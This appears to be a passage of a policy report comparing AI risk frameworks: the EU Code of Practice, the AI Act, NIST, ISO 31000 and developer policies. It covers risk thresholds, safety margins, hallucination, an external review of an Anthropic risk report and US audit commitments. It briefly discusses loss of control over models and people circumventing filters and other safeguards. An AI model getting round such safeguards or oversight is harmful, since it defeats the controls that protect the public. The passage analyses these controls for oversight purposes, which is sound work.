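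No framework in the comparison sets a figure for acceptable risk from AI. Under the European Commission's Code, each developer writes its own acceptance criteria and justifies them to the AI Office. For each of the main systemic risks, the developer must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and where necessary restrict the model or take it off the market.

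The Code requires developers to base its tiers on what a model can do and makes estimates of risk optional. Its acceptance criteria therefore let a capability score replace a risk estimate, a substitution that Touzet and colleagues object to. They point out that analyses based on capability often miss how attackers behave, which targets they choose and the exact path to harm. Two models with the same score on a hacking test could pose very different risks if one is open to anyone and the other only to a few hospitals.

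The Code separately requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate can be in words. One of the Code's examples is a matrix entry that combines "unlikely" with "high". On the climate panel's scale, "unlikely" covers everything up to 33%, so a developer could use the same entry for a catastrophe with a 1 in 4 chance and one with a 1 in a billion chance. Signatories may give numbers instead, as in another of the Code's examples. For harms with little data, a number might be no more than a guess, but the AI Office would still learn more from a wide range than from "unlikely".

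Some companies judge a model by how much risk it adds to the risk that already exists, rather than by its total risk. This makes sense if a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere, because withholding one more model then protects nobody. But the baseline can move. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth new model can be about 2.6 times as risky as the original, even though each increase was small. Ziosi and colleagues also found that companies use different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models.

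OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 explicitly allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change and believe that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A competitor's decision can therefore change how much risk OpenAI accepts.

Touzet and colleagues describe an alternative closer to nuclear regulation. Developers would model how an AI system could cause harm, independent experts would audit the results, and a regulator would compare them with a limit that society set in advance. This would stop developers from choosing their own limit, but it would require estimates good enough for that comparison. Such estimates are scarce for the worst AI risks.

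A regulator also needs enough staff to question what developers submit. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code, the experts who led the drafting said they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, although they expected the rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies. They also warned that the Act's computing power threshold could soon cover hundreds of models if nobody updated it.

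### What the rules require of containment

ISO 31000 lists changing the consequences of an event as one way to treat a risk, alongside avoiding it, making it less likely, sharing it or keeping it. An organisation can therefore follow the standard without containing the risk, as long as it knows and records what risk remains. NIST's framework goes further and recommends that developers show a system can fail safely when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge.

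The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to control the risks they cannot remove through design, and to give users the information they need. Article 15 adds that these systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to stop it.

For the retailer's instalment agent, these duties would lead to some of the barriers that protect its refunds, such as an off switch, but not clearly to a spending cap. A provider could declare the agent 99.5% accurate and test it against thresholds set in advance, as Article 9 requires, without calculating the most that one fault could cost. Singapore's framework is closer to the retailer's approach because it starts by limiting what an agent can reach.

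The European Commission's Code requires safeguards that hold up when people try to defeat them. Its examples include filters on a model's input and output, and gradual release to a growing number of users. Developers must also protect the model against theft. Stelling and colleagues class such security controls as "containment measures", although preventing theft does not limit the harm from a model's ordinary errors.

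Neither the Act nor the Code explicitly requires a developer to show that its safeguards fail independently. A developer with two filters could describe both fully and still leave the AI Office unable to tell how often they miss the same dangerous requests. The most useful addition to the developer's report would be a measurement of how often dangerous requests get past both filters.

### Whether the frameworks understate what nobody knows

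Critics argue that AI risk management gives too little weight to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Developers' own frameworks provide the best evidence for this. Stelling and colleagues, of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

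Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks. Their frameworks concentrate on known categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. For loss of control over an AI system, companies mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they had.

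Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, not what they did, and many of the judgements were subjective. They also measured the companies against a framework that their own organisation had developed, so a low score partly reflects disagreement about what a good framework contains. But a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

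Ziosi and colleagues found in their review that developers often left out safety margins and had no specific guidance on how to present useful risk estimates while being honest about uncertainty. They list this among the field's open problems.

The Code is the strongest counterexample. When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" and accounts for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The European Commission's text gives examples of each, which a developer could turn into numbers if, for instance, it had decided that a model needs stronger security once it can solve 60% of the tasks in a hacking test.

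| What the margin must cover | Example in the Code | What the developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of the risk | The model improves after the assessment | Expect up to 8 points of improvement before the next test, and act at 52% |
| The assessment | Testers fail to bring out everything the model can do | Allow another 10 points for this, and act at 42% |
| The safeguards | Someone circumvents or disables them | Assume that a filter which stopped 99% of harmful requests in tests will stop 95% in use, so five times as many get through |

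A margin of this kind gives developers a reason to test well, because a developer that tests poorly has to act earlier. However, the Code does not specify how large the margin has to be. A developer that allowed one point for each of the first two uncertainties could also call its margin appropriate, and the AI Office would have to argue that it was not.

Signatories' reports to the AI Office must also explain uncertainties about how people will use the model, describe the limitations of the safeguards, and name foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. These conditions correspond to the row in the retailer's register on what would invalidate its assumptions. The Code also addresses unknown risks by requiring open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour. Most of this information goes to the AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary.

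Under the Code, a developer whose model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model need not publish a summary of its report and can give outside evaluators less access. A model that was on sale before the Code appeared can serve as the reference if it meets certain other conditions, even though it never went through the Code's full assessment. Relying on a reference model spares developers from repeating work, but any mistake about the older model carries over to the newer one.

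Other frameworks also acknowledge uncertainty. ISO 31000 advises analysts to tell decision-makers about their assumptions, the quality of their information and the limitations of their methods. NIST recommends documenting any risk that an organisation cannot or will not measure. OpenAI's framework treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability between tests.

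The frameworks do consider uncertainty, but the charge that it seldom has a fixed effect on the decision is well supported. A developer can carefully describe the limits of its tests and then accept the same risk it would have accepted if the tests had no such limits. None of the frameworks has a general rule such as "if the strength of knowledge is weak, assume the upper end of the range", which the retailer could add to its register in one line.

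### Whether the Code covers hallucination

Legal scholars disagree about whether the Code treats hallucination as a systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) says the Code explicitly recognises hallucination as a potential systemic risk that developers must assess and mitigate. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) says the Code's list of systemic risks omits it.

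The text supports neither reading fully. Appendix 1.4 names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

Hallucination is not one of them, so Li and colleagues are right about this list. But Appendix 1.3.2, in both the official document and the Future of Life Institute's edition, lists a tendency to "hallucinate" among the possible sources of systemic risk. In the terms used for the refund agent, hallucination is closer to a hazard than a harm. The appendix also lists "lack of performance reliability", which covers many other errors.

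A signatory therefore has to consider hallucination when it looks for systemic risks beyond the four. If it found, for example, that a model used by millions of patients could damage public health by inventing drug doses, it would have to analyse that risk and decide whether it was acceptable. If it found no systemic risk from hallucination, it would have no further duty under the Code to make hallucinations rarer or contain them.

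The Act's definition makes such a finding less likely, because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues point out that newer models tend to hallucinate less, so it is hard to argue that the problem is specific to them. A possible answer is that people trust a better model more and check it less, which could increase total harm even as the error rate falls. Hacker and colleagues also claim that the Code recognises hallucination as a risk, but elsewhere in the paper they criticise it for sidelining the problem, which is a more accurate description of the text.

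Li and colleagues note that Article 15's accuracy requirement binds only high-risk systems, so a general chatbot that answers a health question usually falls outside it. They also doubt that accuracy alone is the right target, because people may stop checking a system that is nearly always right. They advise providers to also have the system show when it is unsure.

### Anthropic's August risk report

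A dispute over one of Anthropic's risk reports shows what happens when outsiders can test a company's account of its own risks. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies heavily on regular risk reports. Its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. Including expectations provides a kind of safety margin, because the company does not have to wait for proof.

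Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026. The evaluator METR reviewed it in November and concluded that it understated how much progress was accelerating. METR also made its own estimate from internal data in "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026". METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up.

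Five days after METR published that estimate, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. The timing does not show that METR's work caused the decision.

The estimate of a twofold speed-up is for October and covers only well-specified tasks, so we can't tell from it how far off the August report was. But the disagreement is good evidence that a developer's own report can miss an important change, even at the company with the highest score in SaferAI's assessment. Anthropic also deserves credit for letting METR see the data, since a company that refused would have avoided this criticism.

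The public cannot fully check either side because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason may be sound, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could increase the risk in question. But readers must then rely on METR's judgement, and such a review is more useful if the reviewer can at least publish how confident it is and how much it could not disclose.

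### What the White House commitments add

Six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

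Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk. In banking and other risky industries, such executives can object when commercial pressure starts to override safety.

How much the auditors achieve will depend on their independence. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits that were only nominally external. The developer chose and paid the auditor, decided what it could examine, and could sometimes stop it from publishing critical findings. Researchers have proposed that a regulator assign auditors in rotation, that companies pay into a common fund, and that auditors have a legal right to publish critical findings.

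The January standards could require companies to record how uncertain their estimates are and to let auditors test the barriers they rely on. But the commitments announced so far concern how companies check themselves and include no common limit on acceptable risk. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had stayed within its own limit even if most people outside the company thought that limit too high.
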